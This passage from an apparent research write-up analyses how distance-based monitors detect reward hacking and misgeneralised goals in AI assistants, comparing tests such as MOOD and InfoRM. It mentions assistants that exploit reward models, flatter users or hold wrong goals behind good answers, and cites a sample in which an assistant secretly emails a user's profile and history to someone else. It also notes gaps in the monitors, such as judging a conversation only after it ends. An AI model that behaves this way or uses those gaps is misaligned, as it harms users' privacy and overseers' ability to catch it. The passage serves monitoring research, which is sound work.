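Reward hacking may also be unusually easy to detect by distance. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the features, $r=w^{\top}z$. Then the Mahalanobis distance M of any answer satisfies

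$$M\ \ge\ \frac{|r-\bar r|}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward on familiar answers. An answer whose reward is six standard deviations above average must therefore have a distance of at least 6. An assistant that pushes its reward to extreme values can't avoid producing unusual features. The agent in CoinRun pushes nothing to extremes when it runs past the coin, because moving right is what it did throughout training.

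### Distance from whose data

The tests use different networks and different ideas of what is familiar.

| Test | Source of the features | Familiar data | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOD | A separate guard model | The guard model's safe training conversations | Conversations in which an assistant misbehaves |
| Quirky models | The model that answers | Easy questions, answered correctly | Prompts that trigger systematic errors |
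| Sparse features (Chen and colleagues) | The model that answers | About 206,000 safe examples | Harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks |
| InfoRM | A reward model | Answers from before reinforcement learning | Answers that exploit the reward model |

None of these scores measures distance from all the data that shaped the assistant's behavior. In MOOD, a conversation is unfamiliar if the guard model's training set has nothing like it, even if the assistant's training data has thousands of similar ones. Flagging such conversations is still useful because a guard model is less reliable on text that is new to it, but a flag is not direct evidence about the assistant's goal.

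The labels describe behavior too. An assistant may flatter a user because it learned to seek approval or because its instructions told it to, and a monitor that reads only the conversation would give the same text the same score either way. An assistant that has a wrong goal but happens to give good answers would produce nothing that MOOD counts as a failure. The reason behind an answer hardly matters for blocking bad answers, but it does matter for predicting what the assistant will do in the next unfamiliar situation.

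Timing can also be a problem, because MOOD's monitors score complete conversations. In one of its examples of hidden tool use, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation history to someone else before answering. A monitor that scores the complete conversation can detect this leak only after it has happened. To prevent the leak, the monitor would have to score each tool call before the call runs, with less text to go on.

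The multiple-choice models of Mishra and colleagues, which learned to pick option A because the right answer was always there in training, would allow a more direct test. A researcher could write two versions of each new question, differing only in whether the right answer is at A or at C, and check how often the version with the answer at C gets the higher distance score. The words and length would be the same in both versions, so they could not explain a difference in score. Only the arrangement would be new, as with a moved coin. The researcher could then check whether the score is highest on questions where the model works out the right answer and still picks A.
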